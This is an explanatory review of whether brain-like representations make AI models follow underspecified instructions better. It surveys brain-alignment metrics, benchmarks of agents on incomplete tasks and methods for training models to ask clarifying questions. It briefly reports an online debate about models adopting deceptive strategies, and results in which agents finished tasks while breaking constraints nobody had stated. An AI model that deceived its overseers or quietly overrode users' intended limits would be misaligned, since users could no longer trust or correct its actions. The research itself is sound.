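# Does similarity to human brains make AI models follow instructions more reliably?

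## What brain similarity is supposed to do for instruction-following

Brain similarity, which many papers call "brain alignment", is the degree to which an AI model's internal activity matches or predicts the activity recorded in human brains responding to the same input. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, trace the modern work to 2014. That year, one group matched the middle and late layers of image-recognition networks to middle and late visual regions in macaques, and another found a word-by-word correspondence between early language models and the brain activity of people reading a story. Larger language models tend to predict brain responses better. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, found that predictions improved logarithmically as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion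 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

These results have encouraged hopes beyond neuroscience. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that some researchers suspect brain-like language models may be safer and more trustworthy. Whether they are right matters most when an instruction leaves something out, because the person then has to rely on the model's judgement.

### A request with gaps

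Suppose an AI agent is a language model that can open, move and delete files on its own, and a user tells it to "tidy up the project folder before the client call".

"Tidy" could mean renaming files, sorting them into subfolders, archiving them or deleting them. The client might see the folder on a shared screen, in which case a frank internal note about pricing matters far more than the file names. Or the user may only want to find the contract quickly. The old drafts may be useless, or they may be the only record of what the two sides agreed in March. Moving a file may break colleagues' links. The user also hasn't said when the call starts or whether they would welcome a question from the agent. A colleague who had spent a month on the project would resolve most of these uncertainties without thinking about them, and would ask about the rest.

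An underspecified instruction, such as "tidy this folder", leaves open more than one course of action even with the available context. Anyone can check the result of "move every PDF from before June into a folder called Archive" against the words of the request, but checking a tidied folder requires knowing what the user wanted. An agent that carries out explicit commands perfectly may still delete the March drafts the user wanted to keep. Intent recovery means doing what the person wanted where the instruction did not say it, either by inferring it or by asking. To be reliable, the agent must also get the intended result consistently, over repeated runs, different wordings and folders it has never seen.

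### Three kinds of likeness

A representation is the pattern of activity, written as a list of numbers, that an input produces inside a model or a brain. In a language model, the numbers are the activations of its artificial neurons, which researchers can read exactly. Brain activity is harder to measure. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes a few seconds after nearby neurons become active, and each number in a scan summarises a small block of tissue containing many cells. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that such indirect measures can distort or exaggerate features of the underlying activity.

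The most literal kind of brain similarity is similarity in activity. A model has some of it if a researcher can use the model's internal activity in response to the words "tidy up the project folder" to predict the brain activity of a person who hears them. A brain score measures this similarity, usually as the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity on data that wasn't used to fit the predictions.

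Researchers can test whether people and models share concepts by asking both which things belong together, for instance whether a signed contract is more like an invoice or a draft contract, and comparing the answers. Much of the literature on "representational alignment" measures similarity this way, without brain scans, and a high score alone is not enough to predict what a scan would show.

Models can also resemble people in the mistakes they make. Error consistency measures how much a model's mistakes overlap with people's, beyond the overlap that their accuracies alone would produce. An agent with human-like errors would misfile the same documents a new human assistant might, so the user would know where to look for mistakes.

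The three kinds of likeness do not always increase together, so evidence about one cannot substitute for evidence about another. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), a notice from the Swiss university about models of the primate visual system, reports that as models get larger, their match to behaviour keeps improving while their match to neural activity levels off. For language models, *From Language to Cognition* (2025) reports that the match to human reading behaviour declines once the models predict text better than people do.

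### The hopeful argument

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, gives the fullest statement of the hope that brain similarity will improve instruction-following. It describes "specification" as getting systems to "do what we mean, not what we say", including interpreting ambiguous instructions correctly, and lists further training on brain data as one method. The argument is roughly that ordinary training shows a model what people wrote or chose, while brain recordings also carry traces of the process behind the choice, including motives and intentions that people cannot easily put into words. A model that learned to match that process as well as its outcome might then behave as a person would in situations the training never covered.

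The same survey makes an argument from mistakes. Its example of an "alien error" is an image classifier that labels a cow on sand as a camel because it has given too much weight to the background. Engineers can fix any single error of that sort, but there is a long tail of others. A system built on more animal-like foundations should, the survey expects, fail in ways people can foresee. (This part of the case rests on a proposal to train AI through stages modelled on evolution, and the brain-data proposal is separate.)

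Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths approach the question through communication. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), they imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist and a modern chemist watching the same experiment. Both know the materials well, but the alchemist would learn little from the chemist's demonstration because the two categorize the world differently.

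They turn this into mathematics. A teacher knows about a new object and describes it to a student only by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this or to that?" Let ε be the probability that the student's own representation would give the opposite answer. The useful information in each answer is then, in bits,

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε),

and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C. With perfect agreement C is 1. At 10% disagreement it drops to about 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers, and at 25% more than five times as many. At 50% the answers carry no information at all. This is the most exact version of the thought that nine words might be enough for an agent that sees the folder as the user does.

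Under the formula, C rises again past 50% disagreement, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can reverse them back. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, which Sucholutsky and Griffiths found when they compared 491 computer-vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The models most like people and those least like people both learned new categories from a few examples better than the models in between. The researchers conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for learning well from little data, but not necessary. The experiment used images and did not test whether the models could infer what a person wanted.

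Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, came closer to testing behaviour. Their simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten actions described in text, drawn from a set of fifty, and received a noisy score reflecting how moral people judged the chosen action to be. The experimenters fixed in advance how similar the agent took the actions to be, using similarity judgements from a language model. Agents whose similarities were closer to human ones learned the values faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning. In the folder example, an agent scolded once for deleting a signed contract would also leave signed invoices alone, provided it groups the two as the user does. But Wynn and colleagues gave their agent feedback after each of a thousand actions, whereas the user in the folder example gives only one instruction.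 They call representational likeness "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning values.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food place but goes to the fast-food place because she does not know that she can reach the bakery through an unlocked building. An observer who assumes that Alice knows the map concludes that she likes fast food. In simulations of such cases, a program that inferred both what the person wanted and how the person saw the layout got the preference right, while one that inferred only the preference was confidently wrong. A hundred human participants given the same task reasoned more like the first program. That program did better because it modeled the person's view of the layout, including its gaps. Modeling someone's view is different from sharing it,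 and an agent could in principle do either without the other.

Studies of human communication also provide some evidence. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite fMRI work in which a listener's brain activity came to resemble the speaker's during a story, but only when the listener understood it. The finding is equally consistent with the similarity causing the understanding or resulting from it.

### The sceptical reply

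Sceptics generally accept the brain scores and dispute what follows from them. One such dispute took place on the online forum LessWrong, in the comments under So8res (2023), *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a critical response to an essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose. One commenter proposed a case for optimism in three steps: show that models represent human-like concepts and values well, citing fMRI studies including the one by Antonello and colleagues; show that deceptive strategies are unlikely; and show that further training favours whichever concepts a model can already reach most easily. Another commenter answered that the fMRI papers show that one can "sort of model brain activations by language model activations", and that this "seems like a different thing" from representing a particular concept well, let alone one that matters for conduct. The second commenter added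 that the fit would count as evidence if it were good enough to reconstruct brain activity from model activity, and the reverse, without losing function. The first commenter largely conceded the point, saying the papers were mainly examples of method.

The original post also distinguishes an AI that can figure out what people want from one that cares. So8res thinks the ability to figure it out was never in dispute. One of the essay's two authors objected that this missed their argument, which was that human values are easy for a model to absorb and connect to its decisions. In the folder example, an agent that can figure out what people want could say, if asked, that the March drafts matter, while an agent that cares would leave them alone. Brain similarity measured while people listen to stories is relevant at most to whether an AI can figure out what people want.

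Some neuroscience supports the same conclusion. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired "steering" part that sets goals and rewards, and it predicts that the insights most relevant to alignment will come from the steering part. If so, matching a language model to the learning part would miss what matters most for alignment. The brain's language regions, which models match so well, may also be too narrow a target. *From Language to Cognition* followed models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training and found that brain similarity tracked knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than it tracked world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving. Following instructions can require world knowledge, such as knowing that a client should not see an internal pricing note. More hopeful researchers have begun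 to look at other brain regions. *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) uses signals from regions involved in reasoning to improve models on deductive problems.

Advocates of brain similarity acknowledge limits to their case. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that two systems can produce the same outputs from different representations, as two sorting algorithms can produce the same ordered list, and that systems that match early in processing can diverge later. On their account, similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for matching behaviour, but they think representations and outputs are linked closely enough to make similarity worth studying. Mineault and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no one had yet clearly shown a safety benefit from training on brain data. They cite an attempt using scans of people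 making moral decisions that found no effect, though it may have had too little data. They add that brain recordings would have to offer something that cheaper records of behaviour do not.

### What would have to be true

For brain similarity to be a reason to trust the agent with the folder, four things have to hold.

1. The score is real. It reflects a match between model and brain, and not noise, a quirk of the dataset or some shallow feature such as sentence length.
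2. The match reflects shared concepts. The model predicts brain activity because it sorts the world in something like the way people do, at the level of drafts, clients and embarrassment as well as grammar.
3. Those concepts shape how the model reads the instruction. It is not enough for the distinction between a stale draft and a record of an agreement to exist somewhere in the activations. It has to affect which files the agent touches.
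4. The effect survives in use, over a long task, with a differently worded request and in somebody else's untidy folder.

The argument fails if any step in it fails. The agent might still do the job well because it is large or because its developers trained it on many examples of good work, but its resemblance to a brain would give the user no extra reason to expect that. Size is a likely alternative explanation because bigger models predict brain activity better and are usually more capable in general. A simple correlation between brain scores and good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that the similarity itself helps.

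### What users come to assume

Similarity might also change what the person giving an instruction can assume. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) hope that people will be able to converse with AI just as they do with each other. They ask whether users can already assume that a chatbot means the same by its words as a friend would, and answer "Not yet". Two people can talk about an apple while one pictures a red one and the other a green one, because similar experience underlies the word. They also caution that matching representations do not guarantee that a model uses a concept as people do.

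Users may trust a brain-like model to follow instructions before anyone has shown that it does so more reliably. Someone who has heard that a model "thinks like a human brain" could reasonably write a shorter request, leave out the warning about the March drafts and skip the check afterwards. Some of that confidence is justified if the similarity is real and useful, but if it is confined to grammar, the user has left out information the agent needed. Brain scores don't measure this change in users' behaviour, which could cancel out a real improvement in the model. Measuring it would take experiments on what people leave out of their requests and how often they check the folder before the client opens it.

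## Measuring how well a model recovers what was left unsaid

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) applies the definition of an underspecified instruction to an agent's next step. An agent acts by calling tools, such as "move file", and filling in their settings, such as which file to move and where. The paper treats a call as admissible if the tool would advance the request and the settings are supported by the request or by something the agent has already seen. If two different calls are admissible, the context does not determine the next step, and the agent can only proceed by assuming something about the user.

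The same definition extends to a whole task. Let S(q, c) be the set of action sequences consistent with a request q and its context c. The request is fully specified if S contains one sequence and underspecified if it contains several. Whether a request is fully specified therefore depends on context as much as wording. "Move the contract to Archive" has one meaning, but it is underspecified if the folder holds two contracts. "Tidy the folder" is vague, but it would be fully specified if the company had a written tidying procedure and the agent had read it.

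Taken literally, the definition would make nearly every request underspecified, because even a request to rename files usually leaves the order open. She and colleagues exempt settings that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the text of an email. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) count a prompt as underspecified only if it omits essential requirements. In both cases somebody has to decide which differences the user would care about, and a model's score depends partly on that decision.

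### Three kinds of gap

Gaps differ in where the missing answer could come from.

- A default gap is one that almost anyone would fill the same way. The user doesn't need to say that the files should still open after the agent has tidied them.
- A personal gap depends on facts about this user. Whether the March drafts are the only record of an agreement is a matter of fact, but a stranger with excellent common sense could not know it. The agent has to find the answer in the files or ask.
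- An open gap is something the user has not decided. The user may never have considered whether to sort the folder by date or by client. There is no hidden preference to recover, so the agent can offer a choice or pick an arrangement that is easy to undo.

The boundaries between these kinds of gaps depend on context. An agent that has read the user's correspondence may already have information about the March agreement, and a default in one office may be a mistake in another. Still, these distinctions suggest a limit on what brain similarity could do. Sharing people's concepts might help a model fill default gaps, but it would not provide the details of one user's agreement in March.

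### What to score

An evaluation should first score whether the user got the right result. That score alone would reward an agent for a lucky guess and penalise one that stopped to ask a necessary question, so asking needs separate scores.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) treats the decision to ask a clarifying question as a yes-or-no classification. Recall is the share of underspecified tasks on which the agent asks. Precision is the share of tasks it asks about that are underspecified. An agent that always asks has perfect recall, but if half the tasks are underspecified, its precision is 50%. The usual combined score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high.

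These scores treat all mistakes as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability p, a wrong guess would take L minutes to fix, and a question that would settle the matter would take k minutes. Asking is then worthwhile when pL is greater than k. If there is a 5% chance that the March drafts matter, and reconstructing them would take an eight-hour day, deleting them has an expected loss of 24 minutes, so a one-minute question is clearly better. If the agent only moves the drafts to an archive folder, and the user could move them back in two minutes, the expected loss is six seconds, so the agent should move them without asking.

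In practice, k is hard to quantify. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists interruption, delay and lost trust as drawbacks of asking, but does not combine them with its measure of the value of questions.

The last thing to score is consistency. If runs are independent, even an agent that succeeds on 90% of them has only about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. Someone who asks it for the same kind of tidying every Monday has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one failure within five weeks.

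Estimates of reliability depend on whether an agent's successes are independent across runs. An agent might have a 90% chance on every task, or it might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. The average is 90% in both cases, but the share of tasks with five straight successes is 59% in the first and 90% in the second. The second agent is also easier to use, because the user can learn which task to avoid. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k, the share on which it succeeds every time. Of the two, only pass^k is very informative about reliability. With a 50% chance on each of three independent runs, pass@3 is 87.5% and pass^3 is 12.5%.

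### What models fill in without being told

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of a job's requirements and left out the other ten. Automatic checkers, which agreed with human judges about 96% of the time, then scored each response on all 20. The main comparison covered GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all now old.

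The models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. Leaving a requirement out lowered how often models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Without being told, models reliably met 70.7% of format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather when it is relevant. Format requirements look more like default gaps, and Yang and colleagues think developers have in effect trained models to meet them. This explanation competes with any based on brain similarity, since a model can acquire a human-like default simply because its developer rewarded it.

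The models' guesses about unstated requirements were also fragile. Success on these requirements varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as success on stated ones. When a developer released a new version of a model, performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the rate for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text easy to skim.

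Stating every requirement is also only a partial solution. The models followed single requirements 98.7% of the time, but when a prompt contained nineteen, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama's to 79.7%. A program that searched for the best subset to state improved results by 3.8% while shortening the prompts by more than 40%. It can therefore be sensible to leave a requirement unstated if the model meets it anyway.

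### How much agents lose, and how much a question recovers

LHAW, from Scale AI, tests agents on longer jobs. Pu and colleagues began with complete instructions from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many software tools; SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real code repairs; and TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm. They used a language model to find removable pieces of information, deleted one or two from each instruction, and ran agents on the result. They called a gap outcome-critical if the agents always failed, divergent if results varied, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded. They discarded deletions that just created a different valid task, as when "find users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find users". That left 285 instructions.

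Benign gaps are the closest match to default gaps, but only a loose one. The label is based on what agents managed to do, including by looking through the files, not on what a person would have assumed.

Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, two Claude models (Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) and two Gemini 3 models (Pro and Flash). Each model made three attempts at each instruction it was given, both with and without a tool for asking the user questions. Another language model played the user and answered only questions about the deleted information. They report no code-repair results for Opus 4.5. The MCP-Atlas results below are pass@3 percentages, except in the last column.

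| Model | Complete instruction | Gap, no questions | Gap, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 or 77 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |

(Pu and colleagues give two different figures for Gemini 3 Pro's gain, 26 and 31 points.)

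The drop in the third column is partly due to the study's design. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that capable models could already do, and agents had always failed on half of the MCP-Atlas gaps, so scores in the forties are about what one would expect. The recovery is more informative. Models regained between 21 and 32 points when they could ask questions, but none returned to its original score. Pass@3 requires only one success in three attempts, so these agents were probably less reliable than the table suggests.

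Success also depended on what kind of information was missing. Without asking for clarification, models succeeded on 75% to 92% of MCP-Atlas instructions that lacked background context, though there seem to have been only about a dozen of these. When a constraint such as a threshold or a deadline was missing, they succeeded on 31% to 37%, and asking added 29 to 45 percentage points. In a separate test, vague wording could be worse than leaving the detail out. Agents given the phrase "the file" often picked one confidently, while they sometimes noticed a complete omission more easily.

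The models differed widely in how often they asked questions. On the code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and gained nothing, but it had scored 79% without help. On MCP-Atlas, each of GPT-5.2's questions produced less than half as much improvement as one of Sonnet's. A sentence describing the user also changed how often a model asked. Sonnet asked 266 questions when told the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, and 124 when told the user was a "busy executive". Its gain in partial progress was 25.6 points with the first user and 16.7 with the executive.

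*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a separate score for respecting constraints and a comparison of harnesses, the software that assembles what the model sees and runs its tool calls. It tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3), each in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each of the 48 tasks had one complete version and six incomplete ones. Every model and harness ran each version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

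To succeed, an agent had to finish the task and respect its constraints. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much an answer would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. The percentages below are averages over all twenty pairings of model and harness.

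| Change to the task | Finished | Respected constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | n/a |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
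| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who delegates work. Agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, so the output would have looked fine, but every finished run broke a rule that the user had left out. The estimated benefit of answers is so small because the agents rarely asked questions. When the goal was missing, agents often noticed that something was wrong, and some runs were unfinished because the agent had reasonably stopped to ask.

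It is less clear how much the agents are to blame, because the evaluators enforced the hidden constraints whether or not a sensible newcomer would have guessed them. A prohibition on opening a file of credentials may be a default gap, while an approval rule peculiar to one company is a personal one, and the 0% does not distinguish them. Neither benchmark includes open gaps, because each was built from complete instructions that were kept as the answer key, so the imagined user always had a settled preference. The gaps were also fixed in advance, whereas a real user who expects the model to understand may leave more unsaid.

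AM-Bench also shows why average success is a poor guide to reliability. Over the six incomplete conditions, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average, 24.8%. It succeeded at least once in 39.9% of cases and all three times in 11.0%. GLM-5.3 had a slightly lower average, 23.7%, but succeeded all three times in 12.3% of cases. If Flash had an independent 24.8% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded all three times in only 1.5% of cases, so the agents succeeded fairly consistently on some tasks and consistently failed on others.

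Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models did best on complete instructions and worst on incomplete ones. The harness affected how often agents asked questions at least as much as the model did. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A comparison between a more brain-like model and a less brain-like one therefore needs to use the same harness for both, or it may mostly measure the effect of the harness.

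### When the missing information arrives later

Users often leave out details and supply them a few messages later. To test how well models cope with this, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems.

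When an instruction was split across several messages, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with giving it all at once. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so dividing the instruction into pieces did not itself cause the drop. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. A model's good runs (its 90th percentile) got only 16% worse, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but they did it much less consistently.

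The main cause was that models guessed too early. They filled the gaps with assumptions, produced a full answer, and then kept parts of it after the user had supplied information that contradicted it. Repeating all of the user's information in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it had everything from the start. Reducing the randomness in the model's output helped little.

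These results are for models from the first half of 2025 and earlier, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 39% should not be applied to current models. LHAW offers some indirect evidence about the next generation. GPT-5.2 scored 91% on incomplete code repairs when it could ask questions, slightly above its 88% on the complete versions, so it evidently used information it received partway through. On MCP-Atlas, it recovered only part of its loss. LHAW is an easier test in one respect, because the new information answers a question the model chose to ask, and the model is less likely to have committed to a wrong answer by then.

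### Training models to ask

If models lose this much by guessing, the direct remedy is to teach them to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone did not teach a model when to ask. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions about financial tables, where a user might ask for an amount without saying which year. One prompt made the model ask every time. Another let it choose, and it asked on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random. Training the model on example conversations improved its answers, but the trained model never asked anything.

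Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training strengthens those that earn more reward. Besides a reward for the final answer, there are two for asking. The first scores the usefulness of a question by its information gain:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

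A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. The question "Could you provide more context?" produces little gain because the user just repeats the request, while "Which period are you asking about?" produces more because the reply specifies the year. The copy has to stay frozen because the results were much worse when the model in training scored its own questions.

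The second reward depends on when the model asks for clarification. It gains 0.3 for asking when a question is ambiguous and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. It also loses 0.3 for asking when a question is clear, and gets nothing extra for answering a clear question directly.

The model scored 0.581 after training on examples and 0.795 with the full method, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones. Reinforcement learning without the two special rewards reached 0.683, so those rewards account for about half of the improvement. The trained model asked on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Because only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, roughly six in ten of its queries to the user would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues also trained the model with labels showing which questions were ambiguous and a simulated user who knew the answer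 and cooperated, neither of which real users provide as reliably.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applied a similar reward to agents doing customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Deng, Li and colleagues trained a separate small model to watch the agent and insert a question when needed. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the success rate rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. Giving the agent the user's full intentions at the start yielded 18%, so the questions recovered nearly all of the success lost to missing intent.

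The agent still failed more than four times in five. Most of its failures came from being unable to do the task, so understanding the user better would not have fixed them. The gain was also small, about two more of the 115 shop tasks and one or two more of the 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, the average success rate rose 3.7 points, from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about one question asked per task. In a further test, allowing more questions raised success at first, but it then levelled off or fell, apparently because the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

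Matsnev's method needs no training. Before each action, the model writes down one number for how likely the action is to help and another for how incomplete the user's request is. If the incompleteness number reaches 0.5, the model asks the user a question. With a single confidence score, a hard but clear task looks the same as a vague request, and only the vague request calls for a question. Matsnev tested the method with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete. Averaged over the models, the F1 score for asking was about 0.28 higher than with a single confidence score.

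The results varied widely between settings. On household tasks, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions were warranted, but it detected only 48% of the gaps. On shopping tasks, it detected 11%. The agents got better at asking, but their task success across all the benchmarks, including ones with no deliberate gaps, fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev found that the agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and too little on the task.

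In LHAW, giving a model a tool for asking questions recovered 21 points or more on MCP-Atlas, with no further training. A developer who used brain recordings to improve a model would need to compare it with the same model given that tool, and with one trained to ask. A fair test would also report results for default and personal gaps separately. An improvement on default gaps could reflect better shared concepts, while an improvement on personal gaps would more likely mean that the model had learned to look for the answer or to ask.

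## Scoring the match between a model and brain recordings

Most studies measure how brain-like a model is by using it to predict brain recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, and 22 of them used this method.

### Predicting recordings from activations

The predictor, called an encoding model, is separate from the language model. It is a set of weights that converts the language model's activations into predicted brain activity. Antonello and colleagues fitted theirs to recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. The procedure has four steps.

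1. Give the language model the text of the same stories and record its activations for each word, separately for every layer (one of the dozens of stages through which the model passes the text).
2. Match the timing. The scanner takes an image every two seconds and blood oxygen lags behind neural activity, so the researchers resample the activations to the scanner's rhythm and include copies delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds.
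3. For each voxel (a block of tissue, here 2.6 mm across), find the weights that best turn the activations into the recorded activity.
4. Use those weights to predict the voxel's activity during new stories, and correlate the prediction with the recording.

The third step normally uses ridge regression, which picks the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖².

Each row of X holds the activations for one moment, and y is the voxel's recorded activity. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. Without this penalty, a regression on thousands of activations could fit the noise in the recordings. Researchers set α by trying different values on the training data. The brain score is the average of the correlations from the fourth step over all voxels.

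The score depends heavily on the amount of data used for fitting. In Antonello and colleagues' study, a tenfold larger language model improved predictions by about 4.4%, while ten times as many training stories improved them by 122%. Larger models stopped improving predictions at around 30 billion parameters. Counting four delayed copies of each activation, the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of open models, supplied 36,864 values per moment, with only about 33,000 moments for fitting. The researchers suspect that this shortage of data, rather than any loss of resemblance to the brain, explains the plateau.

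### The noise ceiling

A person's brain responds slightly differently each time they hear the same story, and the scanner adds noise of its own. No model can predict that part of the recording. Antonello and colleagues estimated the highest correlation a perfect model could reach in each voxel as

r_max = 1 / √(1 + noise / (N × signal)),

where N is the number of hearings they averaged, "signal" is the variance that a perfect model could explain, and "noise" is the rest. If the noise is three times the signal, the ceiling for a single hearing is 0.50. Averaging ten hearings raises it to 0.88.

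The normalised score is the raw score divided by the ceiling, so a raw score of 0.30 under a ceiling of 0.50 becomes 0.60. If the same encoding model were tested against the average of ten hearings, its raw score would be about 0.53, but its normalised score would still be 0.60. Raw scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. The normalised score is still a correlation, so squaring it gives the share of explainable variance that the model accounts for, here 36%. Dividing by a very small ceiling can push a noisy voxel's score above 1, so Antonello and colleagues treated every ceiling below 0.25 as 0.25.

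Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, defined the ceiling differently. They measured how well other people's recordings predicted one person's, and extrapolated to an infinite number of other people. By that standard, a model scores 100% if it predicts a person's brain activity as well as those other people's recordings would, even if it misses everything peculiar to that person. Their ceilings for three datasets were 0.32, 0.20 and 0.17, so a perfect score on the dataset with the highest ceiling meant a raw correlation of only 0.32. They cite a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings of single cells in the visual system of monkeys.

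### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) require no fitted weights. Both ask whether two systems treat the same items as alike. Suppose a person reads four sentences:

- The lawyer signed the contract.
- The lawyer will sign the contract.
- The dog chased the ball.
- The dog will chase the ball.

Suppose a brain region has two voxels, one for topic and one for tense. The topic voxel is at +3 for the lawyer and −3 for the dog, and the tense voxel is at +1 for the past and −1 for the future. Three hypothetical models also have one activation for topic and one for tense, but at different strengths. In the "tense-heavy" model, the topic activation is ±1 and the tense activation is ±3.

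RSA starts from the distance between each pair of sentences. In the brain region, sentences that differ only in tense are 2 apart, those that differ only in topic are 6 apart, and those that differ in both are 6.3 apart (√(2² + 6²)). In the tense-heavy model, the same distances are 6, 2 and 6.3. The analyst ranks the six pairs by distance in each system and correlates the rankings, which gives 0.50. (Real studies use many more items, and often define distance as one minus the correlation between two patterns.)

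CKA uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives the formula for its linear version as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y have a row for each sentence and a column for each voxel or activation, with each column's average subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the brain region and the tense-heavy model, the numerator is 12² + 12² = 288 and the denominator is 36² + 4² = 1,312, so CKA is 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between two tables of pairwise similarities.

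| System | Topic | Tense | Voxels a linear regression can recover | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain region | ±3 | ±1 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Balanced model | ±3 | ±2 | both | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Topic-only model | ±3 | 0 | one | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Tense-heavy model | ±1 | ±3 | both | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The three methods rank the models differently. Regression can amplify a weak activation, so without noise the tense-heavy model predicts the brain region as well as the balanced one. RSA puts the balanced model first because its distances come in the same order as the brain's. The topic-only model scores lower because it places pairs that differ only in topic as far apart as pairs that differ in both topic and tense. CKA puts the topic-only model first because tense makes so little difference in this brain region that leaving it out lowers the score less than exaggerating it.

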